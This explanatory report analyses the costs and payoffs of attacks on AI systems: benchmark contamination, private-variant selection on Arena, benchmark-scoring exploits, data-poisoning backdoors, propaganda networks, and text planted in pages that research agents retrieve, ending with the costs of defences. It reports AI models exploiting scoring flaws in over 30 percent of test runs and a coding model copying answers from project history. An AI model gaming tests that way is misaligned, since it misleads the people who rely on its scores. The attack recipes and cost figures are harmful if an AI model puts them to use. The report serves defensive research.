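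Tests that require a full written solution take more copies to contaminate. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Up to ten copies barely changed the scores, while about 100 copies brought them close to the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2 percent of the training tokens.

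These models had memorised the solutions without learning the mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell back to almost zero. Sampling the models' words more randomly also removed most of the gain, since one wrong word can prevent a model from reproducing the rest of a memorised solution.

Developers can contaminate a test without knowing it. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) examined programs that learn to grade image captions, using data whose training set contained some of the test items. With each pass through that set, one program's agreement with human graders rose by about two points on the duplicated items and hardly changed on the others. The gain over programs trained without the duplicates grew from 2.5 to 10.4 points.

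### Reworded copies

Larger models can still benefit from leaked answers when the wording changes. *LeakScale* (Divyansh Singh, 2026) used 2,048 new programming tasks with four possible answers each. Nothing in a task revealed which answer was right, so a model could only score by chance unless it had learned the answer in training. Singh fine-tuned two copies of each model, one on each half of the answers, and compared their scores on every task.

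Models of 7 billion and 31 billion parameters that had seen the answers in training scored 3.2 to 10.7 points above the 25 percent expected by chance. Paraphrasing the tasks barely changed the gains, and altering the layout of the data or code still left gains of 2.8 to 5.6 points. The gains are modest given that each answer appeared 64 times in training. They probably survived rewording because the models had to memorise only one fact per task, whereas Schaeffer's much smaller models had to reproduce whole solutions.

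A model can also improve on questions it never saw in any form. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. They did this for MuSR (reasoning about stories), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and MBPP (short programming exercises). The table shows the change in score, in percentage points.

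| Benchmark | Exact copies, seen half | Exact copies, unseen half | Reworded copies, seen half | Reworded copies, unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | +21.9 | +21.3 | +19.8 | +20.2 |
| ZebraLogic | +11.5 | +6.5 | +2.3 | −0.7 |
| MBPP | +16.6 | +2.4 | +8.7 | +7.2 |

On MuSR, the model seems to have learned how to handle that type of question, because its score on a different detective-story test stayed flat. However, the model was close to guessing on the other test throughout, which weakens this evidence. The ZebraLogic results are also hard to interpret because Olmo 3's original training data already contained about half of that test. Olmo 3's developers have since corrected the mistake.

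Each of these experiments took two to three hours on eight A100 chips, or 16 to 24 GPU-hours. At an assumed three dollars per GPU-hour, a gain of about 20 points on MuSR cost between $48 and $72 in computing. This excludes the cost of having Claude Opus 4.5 write the worked answers. A developer who added the same examples to a planned training run would pay almost nothing extra.

The researchers also tried a smaller dose, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with reworded MuSR questions. After ten passes through the data, three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than models fine-tuned on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of that difference came from the clean model getting worse. Spiesberger and colleagues call this dose realistic because it matches how often they found equivalents of each MBPP exercise in Olmo 3's data, but they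 found none for MuSR, so it may be unrealistically high for that test.

Filters offer little protection against reworded copies. The researchers searched Olmo 3's data and found equivalents of every MBPP exercise and about 76 percent of the problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. No standard filter removed more than 6.5 percent of these equivalents. Much of the overlap is accidental, because the web is full of code for common jobs such as flattening a nested list. It would be difficult to prove that a developer added such examples to raise a score.

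### Choosing the best of many attempts

A developer can also raise its score without training on the test, by entering several versions of a model and publishing the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this practice on Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They counted 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard in the month before Llama 4's release, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that also enters models on Arena.

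Suppose a developer enters n equally good models. Chance gives each a slightly different score, and the average best score is

expected best score = true score + σ × m(n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and m(n) is the average maximum of n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. m(n) never exceeds √(2 ln n), so it grows very slowly.

For a model that wins about half of its N battles, the random error on Arena's scale is about 347 ÷ √N points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The table uses this value for identical models. The last column uses a standard deviation of 27 points, which would produce the 50-point gain from 20 variants in one simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

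| Private variants | m(n) | Gain if the models are identical | Gain if scores vary by 27 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.6 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 5.4 | 23 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.8 | 42 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 11.8 | 50 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 12.7 | 54 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14.3 | 61 |

When the models are identical, testing a second variant adds 3.6 points, while testing a 27th adds only about a tenth of a point. Even a small gain may be worth having, because visitors vote for free and developers usually have several candidate versions anyway.

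Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model twice. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error overlapped, and chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. But that also supports the researchers' argument, because a developer allowed to withhold the lower score would benefit from chance.

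*The Leaderboard Illusion* and LMArena disagree more sharply about the size of the gain. A summary in the paper gives about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 from 20. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. Its own simulation, which used real Arena data, produced a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table.

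*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note making LMArena's case, explains most of the disagreement by separating random error from real differences between variants. If the scores vary by 27 points and random error accounts for 6.3, then about 47 of the 50 points gained from 20 variants reflect answers that voters prefer. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. This is reasonable, but a company that enters 20 variants can still outrank one that has a better range of models but enters only one.

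Nobody has published a good estimate of how much real variants differ. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models ranked between them. That gap is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but one pair is too little evidence to estimate how much Meta gained from 27 variants.

New votes gradually remove the part of the gain that comes from luck. If Arena pools old and new votes, an 11-point advantage after 3,000 votes falls to 6.6 points after another 2,000, and to one point after another 30,000. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues instead proposed publishing every score permanently and limiting each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. If the variants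 were identical, that limit would reduce the average gain from 12.7 points to 5.4.

Testing extra variants also gives a developer more of the public's prompts to train on. In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning set from zero to 70 percent. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, which uses an AI judge and a fixed set of 500 prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that this result does not show how human voters would respond.

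### High scores without doing the task

Models can score highly on some tests without having seen the answers or solved the problems. These are often agent benchmarks, in which a model carries out a task on a computer and a program checks the result. If the model can alter what the program reads, it can pass without doing the task. Tests that use an AI judge have a similar weakness, because the text of an answer can mislead the judge.

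Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to search benchmarks for such flaws. BenchJack could read each benchmark's code, including the scoring program, but its exploits could use only information and actions available to a model during a normal test. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, and its exploits got nearly perfect scores on nine of them without completing a single task. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports similar results from April, with scores of 100 percent on six benchmarks and about 98 and 73 percent on the other two.

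Models sometimes exploit these flaws without instruction from the developer. Wang and colleagues cite tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which two leading models of 2025 exploited such flaws in more than 30 percent of runs. They also describe a coding model with a reported score of 81.4 percent, which copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the project's history. Without those answers, it would have scored about 61 percent.

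Many of the flaws can be fixed. On four benchmarks with basically sound designs, Wang and colleagues alternated between finding flaws and fixing them, and reduced the share of tasks open to cheating from nearly 100 percent to under 10 percent. Two of the four had no exploitable tasks left after at most three rounds, but an automated search can miss flaws, so someone else might still find one.

Scoring software can also mark correct answers wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used testing program scored MATH's own reference solutions at only about 70 percent. They worked with its developers to fix the error, which had made models look worse than they were.

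### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

SWE-bench Verified, once the standard coding test for new models, suffered from contamination and faulty scoring. Its tasks come from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024 by having experts review 1,699 tasks from an earlier version, of which 500 made the final set (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

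In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Some tests required a particular function name that was not in the bug report, and others checked for features that the report did not specify.

These problems were difficult for o3, so the 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if all the others were sound, 82 faulty problems would make up 16.4 percent of the 500. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6 percent, less than three points above the record at the time.

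OpenAI also found that models had prior knowledge of some problems. It used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem, and all three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem description for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning mentioned a feature from a later version of the software. The hidden tests required this feature, but the problem description did not.

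Developers train on public code, which included the benchmark's answers, so this contamination needed no attacker. OpenAI does not estimate how many points each model gained, so its finding does not show which scores were too high. The company stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

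### The price of a replacement

OpenAI has published how many reviews went into SWE-bench Verified, but not what they cost. Three experts reviewed each of the 1,699 original problems, making 5,097 reviews. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems in the later audit, making at least 828 reviews. If a review takes half an hour and an engineer costs $100 an hour, both invented figures, the original reviews cost about $255,000 and the audit at least $41,000. The original reviews alone would then cost about $510 for each of the 500 problems OpenAI kept, not counting the cost of collecting the problems.

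By comparison, Spiesberger and colleagues' fine-tuning runs cost $48 to $72 each. The two costs are not directly comparable, because each run spoils the test for only one model. But once the answers are public, every developer may have them, and the benchmark's makers have to pay for a new set of questions.

Keeping the questions private makes cheating more expensive because the developer has to obtain or imitate them. It may obtain them when its model takes the test. Singh and colleagues note that a developer running its model on its own servers receives every prompt that Arena sends to it. The developer would receive a private benchmark's questions in the same way, but would have to work out the answers. Test makers can prevent this by running the model on their own computers, if the developer agrees, or by using each question only once.

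Keeping half of a test private can offer little protection against cheating if the other half is published. On MuSR, training on one half raised scores just as much on the other, so someone who trained on the public half would get almost the full benefit of training on the whole test. On MBPP, training on exact copies of one half added only 2.4 points on the other. A private half therefore offers more protection when its questions differ substantially from the public ones.

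Fresh questions prevent a model from memorising the answers in advance, but a developer can still train on imitations. A developer that needed 125 good imitations, the number of MuSR questions in each half, would pay about $64,000 at $510 each, roughly a thousand times the cost of the fine-tuning. If a language model can write them, as one did for the reworded MuSR questions, the cost could fall to almost nothing. Fresh questions therefore raise the cost of cheating most in subjects where only experts can write convincing imitations.

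Replacing the questions regularly forces both sides to pay again. At the same invented prices, replacing all 500 problems every three months would cost the benchmark maker about $1 million a year, and commissioning 125 imitations each time would cost a cheat about $255,000 a year. Rewriting old questions is cheaper, but the experiments suggest that new wording alone may not be enough for larger models. Changing the numbers so that the answer changes should work better against memorised answers, though it would not stop a model that had learned the question type.

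Private tests also need a limit on attempts. If a developer could enter ten models, each with a true score of 80 percent, in a private 500-question test and publish only the best result, it would gain up to 2.8 points on average. That is almost half of the six points that the record on SWE-bench Verified rose in its last six months as OpenAI's preferred coding test.

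## What an attacker could gain

Raising a test score, planting an opinion or putting a flaw in generated code makes sense for an attacker only if the payoff is greater than the cost. The payoff can be money or something else the attacker wants, such as attention. The table shows what each attack costs and what each figure omits.

| What the attacker gets | Published cost | Kind of estimate | What it leaves out |
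|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M | $60 a year | Observed market price | Any effect on a model |
| A CLIP model that mislabels six of ten chosen pictures | Up to $1,000 | Market price and one training run | Caption checks; whether anyone trains on the data |
| 250 edits in a Wikipedia dump | About 3,850 edits | Calculation from edit histories | Bans and rate limits; any effect on a model |
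| 250 blog comments that survive filtering | About 6,300 comments | Simulation | The price of posting; moderators |
| 2,000 false vaccine articles | $5 | Actual spending | Getting them into a training set |
| A backdoor that produces gibberish | 250 documents | Training experiment | Access; later training |
| A small, effective set of fine-tuning examples | $75 to $150 | Computing cost | Access to the developer's data |
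| Longer answers after preference training | About 5% of labels | Training experiment | Getting hired; quality checks |
| An open-weight model that writes insecure code | Under $100 | Reported spending | Persuading anyone to use it |
| A phone-verified account | $0.08 to $4.93 | Observed market price | Failed codes; later bans |
| A five-star review of the seller's own $24 product | $19.50 | Market prices and an assumed margin | Finding reviewers; fines |
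| First place on Arena, starting from fifth | $440 to $453,000 | Simulation and market prices | Arena's current defences |
| About 20 points on the MuSR reasoning test | $48 to $72 | Computing time at an assumed price | Writing the examples; damage if exposed |

Most of the figures under $150 cover only part of an attack. The MuSR figure comes closest to covering a whole one, because a developer who trains a model on a test can publish the higher score immediately.

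### The break-even probability

An attacker who knows the cost and the payoff can work out how often the attack has to succeed:

break-even probability = cost ÷ payoff

If an attack costs $100 and success is worth $10,000, the attacker makes money on average if more than one in a hundred attempts succeeds. If the cost exceeds the payoff, the attacker loses money even when every attempt succeeds. The cost should include any expected punishment, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

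A seller who gets a chatbot to recommend a product hopes for extra sales, but the evidence that such recommendations raise sales is weak. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) cites only marketers' anecdotes and case studies. The effect of fake reviews has been measured better and can serve as a stand-in. In Sherry He's study, sales rose by about four units a week during a fake-review campaign. On a $24 product with a 40 percent margin and an 8 percent Amazon fee, four extra sales a week would earn about $1,600 a year. This estimate is generous, because the reviews may not explain the whole rise and the rise did not last. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that dishonest sellers could charge 23 cents more, which would earn about $240 a year on 20 sales a week.

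Nobody has published what a higher place on Arena is worth to a model's developer. The nearest public figure is Arena's own annual recurring revenue, which had passed 680 million yuan, or roughly $100 million, according to a 2026 report by IT之家. That money goes to the leaderboard's owner, so it shows only that ranking models is a valuable business. The calculation below assumes that a higher rank is worth 1 to 10 percent of that revenue to a developer, or $1 million to $10 million.

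A criminal who gets a model to write insecure code could exploit the flaw or sell it. In 2021 the exploit broker Zerodium normally offered up to $100,000 for a way to take over WordPress sites remotely. In 2024 its competitor Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for one that worked against Google's Chrome browser. These prices are for flaws in software that millions of people run. A flaw that a model writes into one company's private code would usually be worth far less, and the criminal would first have to find it.

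| Attacker and method | Cost | Payoff | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small seller, 250 surviving comments | $315 | $240 to $1,600 | 20% at best |
| Brand selling 1,000 times as much, same comments | $315 | $240,000 to $1.6 million | 0.02% to 0.13% |
| Same brand, as much text as 250 full documents | $10,500 | $240,000 to $1.6 million | 0.7% to 4.4% |
| Developer rigging votes, no defences | $440 | $1 million to $10 million | 0.004% to 0.04% |
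| Developer rigging votes, new prompt each time | $453,000 | $1 million to $10 million | 4.5% to 45% |
| Criminal, altered open-weight model | $100 | $100,000 to $3 million | 0.003% to 0.1% |
| Criminal, poisoned web text | $640,000 | $100,000 to $3 million | 21% at best |

The comment costs assume five cents per comment. The last row assumes that the criminal needs 500,000 short documents, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment, that 4 percent of planted texts survive filtering, and that placing each text costs five cents. Writing the texts adds about $12,500.

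A small seller has little reason to poison training data, because the likely gain hardly covers the cost of the cheapest attempt. A large brand could easily afford an attempt, but its chance of success may be very small, because little of the planted preference survived fine-tuning in the largest model Graf and colleagues tested.

Exposure could cost the developer far more than the votes. If rigging has a 5 percent chance of causing a scandal that would cost the company $10 million, its expected cost rises from $440 to about $500,000. The break-even probability at the higher payoff then rises from 0.004 percent to 5 percent. Where the leaderboard permits it, a developer can also gain some points without this risk by testing many variants privately.

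One of the criminal's two options costs 6,400 times as much as the other because the cheaper one leaves out distribution. Nobody has estimated how often someone with valuable software would use an altered model to write code.

### Propaganda and the Pravda network

An attacker who isn't seeking money can accept a poor financial return. The Pravda network, also known as Portal Kombat, is a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It has about 150 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to figures from the misinformation tracker NewsGuard cited in the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*.

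The generated vaccine articles cost a quarter of a cent each. At that price, a year of the network's output would cost $9,000 to write. If each article were 500 tokens long and 4 percent of them reached a 15-trillion-token training set, they would make up about 0.0005 percent of it. That is half the share in the vaccine experiment, and it would be spread over many subjects rather than one.

Researchers disagree about whether the network is aimed at AI models. According to Meduza (2025), NewsGuard argues that the network spreads false claims by influencing chatbots' answers "rather than by targeting human readers". One sign of this is that the sites have few readers. The Decoder cites traffic data showing that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. But the sites may have tried and failed to attract people. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports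 that the network has spread pro-Kremlin content since 2014, long before ChatGPT. Its operators may have started with human readers in mind and turned to chatbots later.

More evidence exists about the Pravda network's effects, though the results depend heavily on the questions asked. NewsGuard's 2025 test found that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts, used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 5 percent supported the false claims, and 8 percent cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the claim.

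Alyukov and colleagues also proposed a way to distinguish deliberate "grooming" of models from "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. They reasoned that chatbots should cite Pravda on all kinds of questions if grooming had worked, but mainly on obscure ones if data voids were the cause. Almost all of the 34 citations were on obscure questions. This is good evidence against a broad effect, but it doesn't rule out deliberate manipulation, because a propagandist can create a data void by inventing a story that nobody else has covered.

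Larger studies have mostly supported the lower figures. In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) collected nearly 90,000 answers to 6,000 questions from five models and found much less propaganda than earlier small studies had suggested. Even when the questions were about Kremlin narratives, fewer than 10 percent of answers aligned with those narratives.

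GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models on subjects chosen because mainstream media had barely covered them, and about 70 percent of answers repeated contested or false claims. InternetUA (2026) reported on a study by the think tank Demos in which about one in six of 3,000 answers supported claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation. Researchers in both studies tested difficult cases to find weak spots, so ordinary users would see such answers much less often.

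*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 of AI assistants' answers about Latvia's 2026 election. Of the Russian-language answers, 34.6 percent cited sources that hostile states owned or influenced, compared with 4.0 percent of the Latvian ones. Pravda accounted for only 1 percent of the hostile citations, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The citations appeared most often on well-documented subjects, so data voids cannot explain them either. The researchers mainly blame how the assistants choose sources in Russian.

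These citations come from pages that the assistants look up, so they reveal little about training. To find out whether Pravda has changed a model itself, researchers would have to ask the same questions with web search turned off. The network's funders may not need such proof. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. If this network does the same, alarm about it helps it make that case.

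### Poison Fountain and other protests

Poison Fountain, a protest project launched in January 2026, aims to make AI models worse. It asks website owners to hide links to its data in their pages, so that crawlers collect code with logic errors and other bugs. On its website, the project calls machine intelligence a threat to humanity and says it wants "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). An unnamed insider told *The Register* that its members work for major US AI companies.

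Poison Fountain aims for general damage, which is one of the more expensive goals because Halder and colleagues' results suggest that such damage depends on the poison's share of the data. To supply 0.1 percent of a 15-trillion-token corpus, the project would need 15 million pages of 1,000 tokens each to remain in the corpus. Volunteers pay for the hosting, which keeps the organisers' costs low, but they can't make a developer keep the pages.

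Getting crawlers to fetch junk is easy. Slides from a meeting of the IETF, an internet standards body, describe a site that generates random pages on demand and has answered more than 600 million requests from bots. That count doesn't measure how much of this junk anyone trains on. Some participants also limit their own reach. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for internet forums, hides the poisoned links from users and by default tells crawlers to skip them, so developers whose crawlers follow such instructions should be unaffected.

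There is no evidence yet that Poison Fountain has damaged a model. A related Reddit group, r/poison, had 46,000 followers by August 2026 and once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). A search summary draws on pages retrieved for the user's question, so this probably didn't involve training. Protesters may be satisfied with a screenshot of one absurd answer.

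### Why documented attacks are rare

Researchers have not yet confirmed a case of an outsider making money by poisoning a commercial language model's pretraining data. Five explanations are plausible, and they apply to different attacks.

Text planted in pretraining data may take two years to reach a model, and the attacker never learns which pages got through. This delay and uncertainty give a seller a good reason to avoid pretraining data, but they cannot explain the lack of documented vote-rigging, since an attacker can see the result on a leaderboard within days.

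Fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the brand preference in Graf and colleagues' experiments. Vasilios Mavroudis, a co-author of the 250-document study, told Fortune (2025) that there was "some preliminary evidence" of planted behaviour fading under further clean training. Developers also replace their models often, so an attacker may have to poison each new one. But Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor survived three stages of clean training, so later training is a weak explanation for the absence of attacks on coding models.

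Legal risk probably matters to large companies, which have assets and reputations to lose, but it has not stopped smaller operators from buying fake reviews. China requires advertisers to label advertising. In March 2026, a national television broadcast there exposed a service that plants product recommendations for AI assistants to find, and regulators began a campaign against the practice. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later reconstructed the history of one network of accounts publishing such promotions, using the accounts' past articles. The number of accounts publishing promotions each month did not fall after the broadcast, but titles that ranked products became less common and titles phrased as buyers' questions became more common.

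*Unnoticed success.* A backdoor is designed to pass routine tests, and a model that slightly prefers one brand looks normal. Even a large public campaign can escape attention. Tang and colleagues mapped a network that had published an estimated 466,357 promotional articles through 1,985 accounts, and each article read like an ordinary one. They found the network by ordering two articles about a fictitious company from a commercial vendor and tracing the accounts that published them. Nobody has investigated training data in a comparable way. But failed attacks would be just as hard to see, so the lack of sightings is no evidence that attacks succeed.

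Some attackers have cheaper substitutes for corrupting training data. Criminals who want to infect computers can hide ordinary malware in a model file, as in the cases on Hugging Face. Sellers and propagandists can change the pages that chatbots look up. This seems the best explanation for why sellers and propagandists would not corrupt training data instead, because changing pages is cheap, fast and already done commercially.

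### Changing the pages that chatbots look up

Many chatbots search the web before answering. An attacker who controls one of the pages they retrieve can influence the answer without changing the model, and can check the result by asking the chatbot.

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. It took about 20 minutes, which would cost $33 at an assumed wage of $100 an hour. ChatGPT and Google's AI products repeated the claim within about a day, according to an account posted under Schneier (2026), *Poisoning AI Training Data*. They probably found the page through live search rather than training, despite that title, since a new page could hardly have gone through training in a day. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that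 Germain had no competition because almost nobody searches for this subject. A page about the best running shoes would compete with many others.

For popular subjects, an attacker can add text to a page that already ranks well. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov studied "deep-research" agents, which run many searches and write a report with citations. Across 176 questions, three open systems retrieved 17 to 23 percent of their pages from sites where users can post, and they repeatedly retrieved the same few pages. The researchers inserted text into the search results the agents received, without changing the live web.

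Adding as few as 13 words to one search result was enough to get an attacker's product mentioned in an AI agent's report. The altered text reached the agent in 57 to 76 percent of runs, and when it did, 38 to 51 percent of reports mentioned the product. Multiplying the two ranges means the product appeared in roughly 22 to 39 percent of all runs. The paper's formula supports this calculation, although its abstract seems to apply the 38 to 51 percent range to every report. In a separate test on 460 questions about dietary supplements, altering one page made the agents recommend a fake compound 10 percent of the time.

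These rates apply only if moderators leave the text up. The researchers could not run the full attack on commercial agents from OpenAI and Google without poisoning real pages. After news coverage of the work, a Reddit forum about supplements reported that people were already targeting it and changed its moderation.

Vendors in China sell the service openly as "generative engine optimisation". Tang and colleagues asked nine assistants to recommend products in categories that the vendors' network promotes. Between 4.5 and 20 percent of the pages the assistants cited came from the network, depending on how strictly the researchers attributed them. The higher figure includes genuine coverage of the network's clients. In one campaign, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles naming a bicycle brand, many of them calling it the "king" of a supposed hierarchy. Baidu's assistant repeated the hierarchy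 in two of three answers. The network's accounts on Bilibili, a Chinese video site, had a median of nine followers. As with Pravda, few people read the articles, but these vendors advertise that they target AI assistants.

The service is unreliable, however. In a second set of questions, assistants named the network's clients in 52 percent of answers, compared with 68 percent for leading brands that were not clients. Clients appeared in at least 79 percent of answers in five product categories and at most 17 percent in four others. Publishing more articles made no detectable difference. Some clients were already well known, so the 52 percent does not measure the articles' effect.

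Other tests on the live web also found uneven results. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) describes LIVE-GEO, a benchmark that tested rewritten product pages for 80 brands by publishing them. Some of the average gain in visibility persisted outside the lab, but most individual brands' gains did not. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) studied more than 150,000 answers and concluded that visibility depends partly on factors that publishers cannot observe and that change from week to week.

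Even an unreliable method can beat poisoning the training data if each attempt takes minutes and the attacker can see which ones fail. The method's main disadvantage is that its effect ends when the page disappears or the assistant stops retrieving it. That may be why sustained campaigns are common. Among clients with at least 50 articles in Tang's data, the median length of a client's longest campaign was 196 days. An attacker who wants a hidden trigger in a model's weights still has to influence the model's training or distribute an altered copy.

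### What would separate the explanations

To find unnoticed attacks, researchers could search open training sets for the patterns that exposed the Chinese network, such as near-identical titles on many accounts and bursts of articles about one client. Finding many cases would mean that attempts are common but overlooked. If a thorough search found none, that would suggest that few people are trying.

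For any group they did find, they could test the finished model and an earlier version from before fine-tuning, both with web search off. If only the earlier version preferred the promoted brand, that would suggest later training had removed the preference. If neither version preferred it, the text was probably filtered out or too weak to matter.

Rigged leaderboard votes take effect quickly, so leaderboards can be used to test whether delay is the main obstacle for attackers. If Arena published how many votes it discards as suspicious, outsiders could see whether attackers are more active where results come fast. A low number would be evidence that delay is not the main obstacle, provided that Arena's detection works.

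If China's legal campaign deters vendors, those who remain should charge more for a planted article than they did before March 2026. Researchers can check this by buying articles. An unchanged price would suggest that vendors see little added risk.

If poisoning is rare because attackers have cheap substitutes, they should turn to training data when live search becomes harder to manipulate. If an assistant stopped retrieving pages that anyone can edit, researchers could check whether vendors who manipulate live search began offering to influence models with search turned off. This explanation also predicts that the first confirmed poisoning cases will involve backdoors rather than product recommendations, because an ordinary web page is a poor substitute for a hidden trigger.

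## Which defences raise the attacker's cost most

A defence is a good bargain when it costs the attacker more than it costs the defender. The simplest measure is the ratio

extra cost to the attacker ÷ cost to the defender

The attacker's extra cost is how much more the cheapest attack that achieves the same goal costs once the defence is in place. Making pretraining data ten times as expensive to poison adds nothing to the costs of a seller who can get the same result by spending 20 minutes on a web page that chatbots look up. The defender's costs include money, discarded training data and the loss of honest users, such as voters who leave when a site asks them to log in.

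A defence that multiplies the attacker's work can still cost the developer more than it costs the attacker. Having three annotators instead of one judge each comparison in HH-RLHF forces an attacker to supply about 57,000 more dishonest judgments, but the developer has to pay for 321,600 extra ones. The developer's costs therefore rise by more than the attacker's unless a bribe costs more than 5.6 times the normal fee for a judgment. The extra judgments may still be worth buying because they make the labels more accurate.

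### Closing a route, multiplying the quantity or raising the price

Each defence from the earlier cases acts mainly on one part of the attacker's bill.

| Effect | Defences |
|---|---|
| Closes a route | Hashes reject swapped images; hosting the images prevents swaps; new captions break the link between a false picture and an old caption; removing comments keeps planted ones out; a hash check exposes an altered model file; fixing a scoring program stops models from passing without doing the task; publishing every private score stops developers from picking the best |
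| Multiplies the quantity needed | Quality filters discard most planted comments; rewriting removes most triggers; random copying order and holding periods give editors time to revert bad edits; repeated labelling outvotes dishonest annotators; vote filters discard some rigged votes |
| Raises the unit cost | Logins with voting limits use up accounts; CAPTCHAs add a charge per action; new prompts force an attacker to retrain a detector; fines add to the price of fake reviews; fresh private questions force a cheat to buy new imitations |

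Closing the cheapest route raises the attacker's cost by the difference in price between that route and the next cheapest one. For example, hashes make a 60-dollar domain purchase useless, but an attacker can still plant a picture by breaking into a website before the dataset's makers index it.

### When ten times as many documents matters

*TARE* calls filtering a "constant-factor tax" on the attacker. If a filter removes a share f of the poison, the attacker has to submit 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as much.

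How much this matters depends on the price of each attempt. The table assumes that the attacker needs 250 documents and faces no other filter. The domain price is invented, and the account row adds 26 cents for a US phone verification to five cents for a comment.

| What each attempt requires | No filter: 250 | 90% removed: 2,500 | 99% removed: 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a text, 0.25 cents | $0.63 | $6.25 | $62.50 |
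| Posting a comment, 5 cents | $12.50 | $125 | $1,250 |
| Posting from a new account, 31 cents | $77.50 | $775 | $7,750 |
| Buying a separate domain, $10 | $2,500 | $25,000 | $250,000 |

Even the stricter filter is a trivial obstacle if the attacker pays only for writing, but it is a serious one if every document needs its own domain. Wikipedia edits are even harder to scale up. Getting 250 edits into a dump already takes about 3,850 attempts. If a filter then removed 99 percent of the edits, the attacker would need 385,000 attempts, which Wikipedia's rate limits and bans would make very hard.

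The effects of filters and access controls multiply. In the table, the 90 percent filter alone makes posting comments ten times as expensive, and the account requirement alone makes it 6.2 times as expensive. Together they raise the cost 62-fold, from $12.50 to $775. But the account requirement has this much effect only if each account can post only once. If an account can post 50 comments before the site blocks it, verification adds about half a cent to each comment, raising its price by only a tenth.

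A public filter is also weaker than its removal rate suggests. An attacker who can test drafts against it in private could write 2,500 drafts for $6.25, keep the 250 that pass and post only those for $12.50. The filter then raises the cost of writing, the cheaper step, but not the cost of posting. Private testing saves less where the filter judges the whole page, as in Graf and colleagues' simulation.

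### What filters cost in good data

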